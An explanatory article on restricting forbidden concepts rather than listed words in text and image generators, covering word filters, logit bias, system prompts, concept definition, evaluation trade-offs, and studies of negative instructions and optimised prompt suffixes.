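# Restricting Concepts Rather Than Words in Text and Image Generation by Language Models

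## What is the difference between banning a word and banning a concept?

Text and image generators usually run under rules about what they must not produce. A term-level restriction bans listed words or phrases, and a program enforces it by matching strings of letters. A concept-level restriction bans an idea or a kind of thing, whatever words or images would express it. Either can be written as a single word such as "wine", but the concept-level restriction also bans pictures of wine and descriptions of it that never use the word.

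Suppose an administrator (the person or company that sets the rules for a system) forbids "wine", and a user (the person who makes the requests) asks for a scene at a dinner party. A program with the string "wine" on its list would treat six possible outputs like this:

| Output | Does it express wine? | What the word list does |
|---|---|---|
| "a glass of wine" | Yes | Blocks it |
| "a glass of merlot" | Yes | Lets it through |
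| "fermented grape juice" | Yes | Lets it through |
| "una copa de vino" | Yes | Lets it through |
| a picture of a filled goblet | Yes, to most viewers | Lets it through |
| "a wine-coloured coat" | No | Blocks it |

Four of these outputs express the forbidden concept but get past the list, which raises the violation rate, the share of outputs that express what the administrator forbade. The coat is a case of over-restriction, where a rule blocks something it was not meant to cover. A longer list helps only partly. Adding "merlot" catches the merlot, but adding "port" to catch the fortified wine also blocks the word when it means a harbour, and no entry catches the goblet.

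### Who wants a concept kept out

A clinic that treats alcohol dependence might run a chatbot for its patients and want it never to dwell on wine, under any name. Its staff would object to a loving description of a Burgundy as much as to the word "wine". But they would still want the chatbot to answer a patient who asks whether a new medicine is safe with a glass of wine. A service that makes illustrated stories for children might also want to keep alcohol out of both its text and its pictures.

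Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells filters for chatbots. Its page *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a bank whose assistant should avoid investment advice or cryptocurrencies. Customers can ask for investment advice without using the word "investment" or "advice", as in one of the page's sample phrases, "Should I invest in gold?"

A word list is the right tool if a publisher objects only to company names appearing in its texts. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* recommends word filters for this sort of job and includes competitor and product names among its examples. But if the publisher wants no reader to recognise the company, it also has to ban phrases like "the search giant from Mountain View", which means it is banning a concept.

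Companies that generate images have legal reasons to restrict concepts as well as words. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* covers a lawsuit in which Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal accuse the image-generation company Midjourney of copyright infringement. Midjourney's generator can produce protected characters such as the Minions, according to *Im Rechtsstreit mit Disney und Universal* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten. Banning the word "Minions" would do little to prevent this, because a user can ask for small yellow creatures in goggles and dungarees. People also can't inspect every image by hand. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's services, which include the chatbot ChatGPT, generate 4 billion images a week.

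### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, equates a token with roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. In its example, "ChatGPT is great!" is split into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The space before "is" belongs to the token, so "wine" at the start of a line and " wine" in the middle of a sentence can be two different tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. An algorithm picks the vocabulary by frequency, so common words tend to get their own token, while rare words are split into several.

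Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which many layers of computation then update based on the surrounding tokens. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer. Barolo's example is "bank", which starts with the same numbers in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a deposit but ends with very different ones. Similarly, "wine" in "wine-coloured coat" should end up with different activations from "wine" in "a glass of wine".

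From the activations at the last layer the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It can also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and a very low one makes the top token almost certain.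 Because the draw is random, the same request may produce wine on one run and water on the next, so a single output that obeys a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction works.

In the toy case, banning "all" by subtracting 100 from its logit drops its probability to practically zero. The other three probabilities must still add up to 1, so "the" rises to 0.59, "your" to 0.26 and "that" to 0.15, all by the same factor. If " wine" is banned after the text "She raised a glass of", the next most likely token gains the most probability, and that may well be " champagne" or " red". Words that mean nearly the same thing fit the same gaps in sentences, so a ban is likely to shift probability to a near-synonym.

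Most administrators never adjust logits and instead write a system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin define as the text that comes first in the model's input and sets its task or role. The program places this text before the user's message without showing it to the user. The system prompt of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, ran to 1,700 words and included an instruction not to provide information that could be used to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This instruction restricts a concept in plain English without naming any substance. Nothing enforces it mechanically. The model processes it as tokens, like the rest of the input, and it affects the output only through the activations and logits that follow.

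### How an image generator produces a picture

Two families of image generator dominate, according to *Semantic Context Matters* (2025): diffusion models and autoregressive models.

Diffusion takes its name from physics. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, compares it to a sugar cube dissolving in tea. In training, engineers add random noise to real pictures a little at a time until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to estimate how much of a noisy picture is noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of what the model estimates to be noise. Early systems took about a thousand steps per picture, and later methods brought that down to a handful.

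The text prompt acts at every step. In a common method, classifier-free guidance, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program combines the results:

combined estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with the prompt − w × estimate without it

When w is 0, the prompt has its ordinary influence. A larger w exaggerates the prompt's effect, so the picture follows the request more closely. The prompt is present only as numbers that shift each step in some direction. A request for "a candlelit Roman banquet" may therefore fill the table with goblets of wine that the user didn't mention.

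An autoregressive image generator works much as a language model does. One network cuts the picture into patches and replaces each with an entry from a fixed codebook, turning the picture into a sequence of tokens. Shirvani describes a model named Parti that uses a 32 by 32 grid, or 1,024 tokens per image. The generator takes in the text prompt and predicts the image tokens one after another, then a further network turns the finished sequence back into pixels. An administrator can ban the tokens for "wine" in text, but there are no equivalent image tokens, because each one encodes only the look of a small patch. The same dark red patch could appear in a goblet of wine or a velvet curtain.

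Companies don't always disclose whether an image generator is a diffusion model or an autoregressive one. OpenAI (2025) described its DALL·E generator as a diffusion model and the image generation built into GPT-4o as autoregressive. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that the company declined to say which type Images 2.0, released in April 2026, is. Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes as developing a basic prompt into a researched, thought-through image. A forbidden concept can therefore enter while the system is working out what the picture should contain, before it generates any pixels.

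### Four grains of restriction

The narrowest restrictions act on single tokens. According to an OpenAI help page, programmers can assign a token a number between −100 and 100 to make it less or more likely to appear. In the page's example, they make "pot" less likely, with and without the leading space, and ask the model to finish "To make soup, you'll need a". The answer may then be "saucepan". The page also warns that a banned word can return with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens, and that making part of a word less likely affects other words containing that part. The technique has been available since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, by the makers of a storytelling game, describes using it to let players ban words from their stories. In another of the article's examples, GPT-3 is asked for the capital of France after the tokens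 for "Paris" have been made less likely, and it replies that France is a country.

When a filter bans terms, it doesn't matter which tokens the model used to produce them. AWS's word filter looks for exact matches in the finished text, and a customer can list up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. If an administrator lists only "wine", the filter will catch that word but miss "merlot".

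The same AWS product has a separate tool for concepts. The administrator gives a topic a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases, and the filter checks requests and answers against that description in context. AWS tells customers to catch individual words or names with the word filter instead, so the administrator has to know whether they need to ban a word or a concept.

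Broad attributes such as toxicity or sentiment are coarser than concepts. They describe the character of a text rather than its subject, so a paragraph about wine can be toxic or civil. In *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) place concepts between these attributes and single words. They argue that concept constraints are harder in one respect, because following them takes knowledge of the world. In one of their examples, the instruction asks for sentences about British citizens and forbids any mention of a politician. GPT-3 continued with William Lamb, Viscount Melbourne, who served as Home Secretary and Prime Minister. A word list would miss this violation because the sentence does not contain the word "politician", and recognizing it requires knowing what a Prime Minister is.

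### Why a concept has no fixed list of tokens

The obvious way to extend a word ban to a concept is to list everything that falls under the concept. Chen and colleagues did something similar to score outputs automatically. They took the instances of each forbidden concept from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and Wikidata, a database of facts, then searched the output for those names. This is a sensible method for an experiment with more than a thousand constraints, but they acknowledge that such databases cannot capture every relevant entity.

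A list of banned words for wine would start with names such as merlot, cabernet, pinot noir and pinot gris, but it would also need regions, vineyards and brands in every language the model can write, and it would never be finished. Barolo cites a regularity in large collections of text: the number of distinct words grows roughly as the square root of the length, so new words keep appearing as the text gets longer. Splitting the entries into tokens makes things worse, because "pinot noir" may become "pinot" and "noir", and a ban on "noir" also blocks "film noir".

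Descriptions are a bigger problem than names, because people can make up a new one whenever they like. "They opened the 1982 and let it breathe" is about wine, but none of its words is specific to wine. In *ORES*, Ni, Wu and colleagues (2023) paired 100 image requests with concepts that an administrator might forbid. One method they tested deleted the forbidden words from the request before passing it to a diffusion model. The resulting picture avoided the concept only about 2% of the time, since most requests had never named it. With "golden brown" forbidden, a request for a golden, caramelized dessert still produced the colour after "golden" was deleted, because "caramelized" implies it. "Microsoft's founder" brings up Bill Gates in the same way. The 2% applies to hard cases, because Ni and colleagues chose requests that were likely to bring the concept into the picture. Ordinary users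 would presumably name the thing they want more often.

That experiment filtered the request. A word list cannot filter the finished picture, because a painted goblet contains no text to compare with the list. A person or program enforcing the ban has to recognise wine by its look and setting, and a goblet of grape juice may look exactly the same.

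## What has to be specified before a concept can be restricted?

The word "wine" alone doesn't settle whether a painted goblet breaks a ban on wine. The administrator also has to specify beforehand, for example, whether grape juice in a goblet counts and whether it matters who will see the picture. Otherwise, whoever enforces the ban will decide, perhaps differently each time.

### The restriction as a formula

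Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from a set P of permissible outputs, which the provider of the model chooses. A filter f then treats each output x as follows:

f(x) = x, if x belongs to P

f(x) = x′, otherwise, where x′ also belongs to P

The replacement x′ might be "I am unable to answer". In a concept-level restriction, a checker C determines which outputs belong to P. C(x, c) is 1 if output x expresses the forbidden concept c and 0 if it doesn't, so P is the set of all x for which C(x, c) = 0.

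A model that answers every request with "I am unable to answer" satisfies this definition perfectly, because all its outputs belong to P and the filter never has to change one. The restriction therefore needs a second condition. Let u be the user's request, and let S(x, u, c) be 1 if x serves whatever part of u the ban leaves untouched. A good output meets both conditions:

C(x, c) = 0 and S(x, u, c) = 1

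A user who asks for a dinner party with wine should still get the dinner party, and the missing wine doesn't count as a failure. If the user asks only for a description of a Burgundy, nothing permitted remains, so a polite refusal is the best output. Researchers define S differently. Chen and colleagues check that a text stays on the requested topic, while Ni and colleagues want a picture that differs as little as possible from the one the generator would have made without the ban.

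The checker can match strings or judge meaning. A string-matching checker sets C(x, c) to 1 if any entry on a list occurs in x. It gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can inspect the list. But a list of slurs can miss a statement such as "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains none. The example comes from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators. A checker that judges meaning is a person or a model that reads x alongside a description of c. Such checkers can disagree, and in the *Safety-Flag* example two of the three models flagged the statement and one let it through. Even a perfect reader's verdict would depend on how the administrator had described c.

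### Is a kitchen knife a weapon?

The obvious way to specify what falls under a concept is to define it. According to the classical theory, a concept consists of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the stock example of "bachelor", which applies to something if and only if it is an unmarried man. The usual test of a definition is to look for counterexamples, a method that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces to Socrates.

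"Weapon" is hard to define. "An object made to injure" excludes a kitchen knife, even in a scene where one character stabs another with it. "An object that can injure" includes the knife, but also chairs, bottles and cars. "An object that someone uses, or means to use, to injure" correctly includes the knife in the stabbing and excludes it when someone is chopping onions, but it also excludes a sword in a museum case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have found few successful definitions, none of them uncontroversial, and that dozens of papers have failed to produce an agreed definition of knowledge.

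An administrator could instead list instances, such as gun, sword and grenade, but the list would omit objects that become weapons through use. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a study of language models, found the same gap in published ratings of how typical objects are of their categories. The ratings cover only recognised members of each category, so about 97% of possible object-category pairs are blank. Treating a blank as zero would be wrong, because a hammer, for example, has no rating as a weapon but is a decent one.

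The third option is to give typical examples and let the checker generalise. This is close to prototype theory in psychology, in which a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties that the concept encodes. The theory explains why people call an apple a fruit faster than they call a plum one. It explains considered judgments less well, since most people, including children, hold that a dog remains a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* reports that an item's appearance tended to raise its typicality, while its underlying nature tended to raise its membership of the category. For example, a toy pistol looks like a typical weapon but isn't one, while a walking stick with a hidden blade is a weapon but doesn't look like one. In a picture, the checker can often judge an object only by its appearance,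 so a ban on weapons in pictures will probably have to cover toy pistols.

Some of the uncertainty is in the concepts themselves. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had thirty students judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about bookends, and they often contradicted their own earlier answers on borderline items like this. Better training of the people who apply a ban won't remove this disagreement, so the administrator has to rule individually on borderline cases such as cooking wine, alcohol-free wine and communion wine.

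A model may also differ from people in which examples of a category it treats as typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories with the lists of numbers that more than 40 language models use to represent the same words. The models' groupings matched the human categories well above chance, but for most models the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The comparison used internal representations and left out closed models such as GPT-5, so a current model might match human judgements better if asked directly. Still, an administrator who gives three examples of a weapon can't assume that the model will generalise from them as a person would.

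Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested written rules against examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. With only a short description of each forbidden category, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules on scope and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. The researchers also tried giving the models ten examples per category, chosen at random, for being typical of the category, or for resembling the post under review. Typical examples worked best for most models, while examples resembling the post made the models flag far too many posts. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with typical examples. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a checker catches most violations and seldom flags anything else.) Either method can therefore work where a short description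 is not enough, though examples cost nearly three times as much to run on that model.

### Car, vehicle or transport?

A ban on "car" could have several purposes. A carmaker might want its chatbot to avoid mentioning rival models, so "car" is far too broad. The publisher of a story set in 1750 wants no motor traffic, so "car" is too narrow, but "transport" is too broad because it also excludes horses. One of Chen and colleagues' test items asks for text about motor vehicles that doesn't mention cars. A system passes if it writes about lorries, but fails if it avoids motor vehicles altogether.

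Rosch (1976) describes classification as treating things that are not identical as equivalent, and the administrator has to choose how much difference to ignore. People tend to name things at a middle level of generality, such as "car" rather than "vehicle" or "hatchback". An administrator is therefore likely to write "car" even when they mean a broader or narrower category.

Finer distinctions are also harder to apply. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) measured how much expert lexicographers and models agreed on which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts scored 0.60 with each other on fine-grained senses, and the best models scored 0.55 with the experts. The difference between these scores was no longer significant when the researchers merged the senses into coarser groups. A broad ban is thus easier to apply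 consistently, but it blocks more content.

People can easily overlook the need to choose a level when a concept is abstract. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model told to minimise harm may count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too, and may switch between these readings unpredictably. They have several judges apply a rule to the same cases, then revise its wording where the judges disagree. On 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots, this made the verdicts significantly more consistent. An administrator could do the same with a draft ban, but would also have to read the verdicts, because the judges might all agree on a reading that the administrator did not intend.

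### Does a warning count?

A school might want its chatbot to say "Never take pills from a stranger at a party", even though the sentence is about drugs. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. Quotations are also mentions, and so are many rebuttals, because people who argue against a slander usually have to repeat it.

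Whether a mention breaks the ban depends on what the ban is for. The alcohol clinic wants to discourage drinking, so its chatbot should be free to warn about wine. A company that wants to keep a merger secret needs to ban even denials, because denying that a merger with a named rival is planned reveals too much. Denying something without showing it is even harder in pictures. A "no alcohol" sign, for example, usually contains a drawing of a bottle.

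Models have had trouble distinguishing mention from use. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do so, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.2, still tended to over-flag quoted and joking language.

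Zhang and colleagues also show that "harmful" can mean at least three things: that the wording is offensive, that the author means harm, or that the text contains detail someone could act on. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks a rule against harmful intent but not a rule against usable instructions, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1, one of the four models tested, flagged it under both rules. When these two rules called for different verdicts on a real chatbot conversation, the models got both verdicts right only 6% to 17% of the time. These figures are approximate because the "right" verdicts came from a formula applied to another model's scores, though five human annotators mostly agreed with the formula on a sample. The annotators agreed with one another more often about usable detail (83%) than about intent (71%) or wording (70%).

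An administrator who forbids "drugs" has to say whether the ban covers the word, approval of drug use, or instructions. A novel with an addict in it might break only a ban on the word, while a neutrally worded recipe for methamphetamine breaks the ban on instructions, which matters most.

### Does a hint count?

The administrator has to decide how strongly a text must imply a concept before the restriction applies. If the concept is wine, "a glass of merlot" necessarily refers to it. "He woke with a purple tongue and a headache, and swore never again" makes it likely that he drank wine, while a corkscrew on a kitchen table only brings wine to mind. One workable rule is to specify a reader and a question, such as whether an adult who read the text would say that someone in it had drunk wine.

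A ban on wine that covers loose associations soon becomes unworkable, because it also excludes grapes, cheese and most references to provincial France. A ban that covers only what the text strictly implies still allows details such as a character's purple tongue, from which a reader could infer wine. That may be acceptable in a children's story, because a six-year-old is unlikely to make the inference. Several details that are harmless on their own can also suggest the forbidden concept when they appear together.

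### Who is reading, and what came before

The same output can be acceptable in one setting and a violation in another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an adult platform with strict age limits, which may reasonably allow legal sexual content while still blocking exploitative material. The concept itself can also change with context. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that someone thinking about hunting birds draws on different information from someone thinking about keeping them as pets. A ban on "birds" written for a hunting forum may therefore not suit a pet shop.

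Whether a message expresses a concept can also depend on earlier turns of the conversation. "Pour me another" expresses wine only if the previous drink was wine, and a checker that sees one message at a time cannot detect this. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, which judged each post alone even though a reply may be rude only in the context of its thread. The formal definition should therefore have a third argument, C(x, c, h), where h contains the conversation so far and a description of the audience.

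### What goes in the gap

Once the checker finds a violation, the system can refuse, leave the forbidden part out, or substitute something else. If a user asks for a banquet scene with wine, leaving the wine out gives empty goblets, while a substitution might fill them with pomegranate juice. For a picture, either seems better than a refusal, which would lose the whole banquet.

The same choices work badly for other requests. Coq au vin is bad without the wine, though stock and a little vinegar may be an adequate substitute. Substitution is dangerous when a patient asks whether a medicine is safe with wine, because a true answer about grape juice could lead the patient to drink wine. In that case, the system should refuse openly and refer the patient to a pharmacist, unless the administrator has allowed warnings.

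The replacement must also obey the ban, since x′ must belong to P. If the ban covers mentions of wine, "I'm sorry, I can't discuss wine" breaks it. An administrator who wants to exclude the word completely needs a refusal that doesn't state its reason, but then the user may not know what to change.

### Why one score misleads

Any evaluation needs two measures, because a system that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero. Avoidance is the share of outputs that don't express the forbidden concept, or 1 minus the violation rate. Preservation is the share of requests for which the system still fulfills the permitted part.

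In an invented example, a chatbot forbidden to express the concept of wine receives 100 requests, all for something besides wine. Without the ban, 40 of the answers would include wine. A word filter that refuses any answer containing the string "wine" stops 25 of those 40, but it also refuses 3 harmless answers about wine-coloured clothes. A rewriting system removes wine from 36 of the 40 but ruins 6 of those 36 answers, and it also ruins 2 of the 60 answers that had no wine in them.

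| System (invented numbers) | Avoidance | Preservation | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word filter | 85% | 72% | 57% |
| Rewriting | 96% | 92% | 88% |

A system that never answers scores best on avoidance alone. The last column, like Chen and colleagues' main score, counts only answers that meet both conditions. This gives a low score to the system that refuses everything, but it also ranks the word filter below no restriction at all, although the filter lets through far less wine. The alcohol clinic would surely prefer the filter. A combined score depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, so it is safer to report the two measures separately and let the administrator weigh them.

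A single metric can make a moderation system look better than it is. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, every post that Bluesky's own moderation system had flagged was a violation, so its precision was 1.00. But its recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.12. Accuracy would also have been misleading, because only 2.7% of the posts broke the rules, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 97.3% of the time.

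Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that lowering the score at which a detector flags a post caught more hate speech but also produced many more false alarms. Much of the confusion came from swearing that wasn't aimed at any protected group. A fair test of a ban on wine therefore needs both requests that lead to wine and requests that only resemble them, such as a child's question about how grapes grow.

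### Forbidding some concepts or permitting only some

An administrator can also list the permitted concepts instead of the forbidden ones. An output is then permissible only if everything it expresses is on the list, whereas a ban allows any output that expresses none of the forbidden concepts. The two rules can give identical results in cases the administrator foresaw, but a concept nobody thought of is allowed under a ban and excluded by a permitted list.

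Unforeseen requests lead to violations if a restriction lists what is banned, and to over-restriction if it lists what is permitted. Suppose a service for children's stories bans alcohol, drugs and weapons. If a child asks for a story about a fox who bets his house on a card game, the story goes through, because nobody thought of gambling. A list that permits only animals, family, school and weather would stop the card game, but it would also stop a story about a grandfather's funeral, which a grieving child might need.

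The strictest permitted list is a fixed set of approved outputs. Glukhov and colleagues note that this rules out unexpected outputs but also limits how useful the model can be. A list of permitted topics is looser, but it brings back most of the earlier decisions, such as whether a wedding falls under "family". The administrator must also decide what incidental content to allow. Without such an allowance, almost nothing will pass, because nearly every text touches on many concepts. A story about a family picnic, for example, contains food, grass and probably a car.

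The choice depends largely on whether it is worse to allow harmful output or to refuse harmless requests. A bank that could be sued over a single piece of bad investment advice may accept a chatbot that refuses some harmless questions. A general story-writing tool with the same kind of list would refuse much of what its users ask for.

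## Does it work to tell the model not to mention something?

The simplest way to keep a concept out of a model's output is to add a line such as "Do not mention wine" to the system prompt. This method is popular because it takes effect immediately and needs no access to the model's internals. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts embedded in software, about 31% of the prompts contained at least one negative instruction.

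Telling a model not to mention something can backfire because the instruction puts the forbidden word into the text the model reads. A request for a Roman banquet may not contain the word "wine", but if the prompt adds "do not mention wine", the model computes each new token partly from the activations for "wine". The instruction makes wine less likely to appear only if the effect of "do not" outweighs the effect of the mention. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), the OpenHermes chat models brought up a subject slightly more often with an instruction to avoid it than without one. The paper's remedy was further training, which takes far more work than editing a prompt.

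### When the banned word comes back

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied this failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". The model had to answer in exactly one word, first freely, then with the natural answer banned. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted any that contained the banned word as violations.

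Rana's main variable is semantic pressure, or P0. This is the probability that the model would begin its answer with the forbidden word if there were no ban:

P0 = sum over spellings v of P(v | prompt) × P(the word ends there | prompt, v)

The spellings include "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a leading space. The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". Rana then fitted a curve that predicts the probability p of a violation from the pressure:

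p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

For a prompt with a P0 of 0.9, the expression in brackets is −0.47, and applying σ gives 0.39, so the model should break the ban in about 39% of its answers. The predicted rate is 5% when P0 is 0 and 45% when P0 is 1.

The measured violation rate rose from 5% for prompts with P0 below 0.2 to 44% for prompts with P0 of 0.8 or more. So even when the model was almost certain to answer "Paris", the ban worked more often than it failed. The curve could help an administrator estimate how many of a thousand requests will fail, but individual prompts scatter widely around it, so it is little help in predicting whether a particular request will fail.

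### What happens inside the model

Rana also compared how the model behaves when a ban fails and when it works. For this comparison, a ban failed if the model still gave the forbidden word when always picking its most likely next token, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

Let P1 be the probability of the forbidden word with the ban in place, so P0 − P1 is how much the ban lowered it. When P0 was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes but by only 0.19 in failures. When P0 was below 0.2, the ban lowered it by 0.02 in successes and raised it by 0.41 in failures. Overall, the reduction was 0.63 smaller in failures than in successes with similar pressure.

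Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, as Rana acknowledges, because a prompt fails only if the word is still likely under the ban. The rise at low pressure is also partly expected, since a word that starts below 0.2 can hardly become the model's first choice without rising. But in the 62 low-pressure failures, the model would probably have said something else if the prompt hadn't mentioned the word.

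The difference between success and failure appears late in the computation. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and Rana estimated at each one how likely the forbidden word would be if the model stopped there. The probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. For high-pressure prompts with the ban, it ended at 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures. Without the ban, it ended at about 0.93 in both groups.

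In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, including those of the ban, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The feed-forward network raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. The ban therefore had some effect in both groups, but in failures its effect was weaker and the feed-forward network raised the logit more.

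To test whether these late layers cause the difference, Rana took a model's activation from a run without the ban and inserted it at the same layer of a run with the ban. Swaps in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. When the model had obeyed the ban, a swap in layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38, so the late activations had been suppressing the word. When it had broken the ban, a swap in layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the ban had made those activations more favourable to the word.

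Rana sorts the 624 failures by what the ban did to the word's probability:

- It raised the probability in 27.2% of them, as one would expect if naming a word primes the model to produce it.
- It lowered the probability by more than 0.1 in 39.9%, but not by enough.
- It made little difference in the remaining 32.9%.

The first version of the paper gave priming a much larger role. Rana had not yet checked how often the supposed signs of priming appear when a ban succeeds. One of these signs was that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This occurred in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it can't explain the failures. Naming the forbidden thing is therefore at best a partial explanation of why bans fail.

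These results come from one small model and an unusually hard task. A model asked to name the capital of France in one word without saying "Paris" has no good answer left, whereas a story about a dinner party can easily leave out wine. The test also checks only for the forbidden word, so "Lutetia", the Roman name for Paris, would count as a success.

### Searching for a better instruction

*Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still uses an instruction, but has a program search for its wording. The task, called adaptive content restriction (AdaCoRe), is to keep a list of terms out of a model's answers without changing the model or how it picks tokens. In one example, a chatbot talking to someone with an eating disorder should avoid the word "fat", which is harmless in most other settings.

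The program starts with "Please exclude words:" and the list, placed after the user's request. It then replaces tokens in this suffix for up to 20 rounds, looking for replacements that reduce the sum of three losses (scores for which lower is better):

- The restriction loss adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in the forbidden terms, averaged over the positions in the answer.
- The quality loss is the negative log-probability that the model, given the suffix, would produce the answer it gave without the suffix.
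- The semantic loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the request and the answer, a measure of how close they are in meaning.

The first two losses conflict because the original answer often contains the forbidden term. When Li and colleagues dropped the quality loss for lists of three terms on Llama 3.1 8B, avoidance rose from 43% to 47%, but answer quality fell from 0.60 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

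For testing, they built CoReBench, a set of 400 prompts meant to draw out 80 terms in eight categories, such as company names, fast foods and endangered species. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the researchers discarded any that failed to produce the term in all four of the models they tried. The table shows averages over lists of three, six and nine terms. Each cell gives avoidance first, then quality, as rated by a language model.

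| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction before the request | Plain instruction after the request | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16%, 0.68 | 26%, 0.54 | 35%, 0.45 | 50%, 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 19%, 0.69 | 23%, 0.62 | 39%, 0.37 | 56%, 0.41 |
| Vicuna 7B | 26%, 0.44 | 25%, 0.39 | 70%, 0.17 | 80%, 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1%, 0.78 | 18%, 0.70 | 46%, 0.45 | 55%, 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3%, 0.67 | 8%, 0.61 | 38%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.49 |

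A plain instruction did little when it came before the request. Putting it after the request worked much better but made the answers worse. The optimised suffix added another 6 to 17 percentage points of avoidance at roughly the same quality, but four of the five models still used a forbidden term in about half their answers. Vicuna avoided the terms most often, but its quality score of 0.12 suggests that it did so largely by giving useless answers. The samples are small, with only 30 test prompts per model for the three-term lists.

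A search takes 7 to 30 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, and the administrator has to repeat it whenever the list changes. The search also requires access to the model's internals, although a finished suffix can be used elsewhere. On Poe, a website that hosts many chatbots, the suffix raised average avoidance for Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 54%.

AdaCoRe restricts terms rather than concepts, so a suffix optimised against "wine" may still allow "merlot". It can also restrict too much, because the restriction loss penalises each token of a term separately. A ban on "apple pie" therefore makes "apple" less likely everywhere.

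### What a ban does to the rest of the answer

A model can follow a ban and still give a worse answer because of it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for explanations and advice, with added instructions such as not to use commas or the word "the". The models mostly complied, but their answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive. When the researchers checked a sample claim by claim, the restricted answers contained only about half the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Comprehensiveness fell more for Llama 3.3 70B (35%) than for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (26%).

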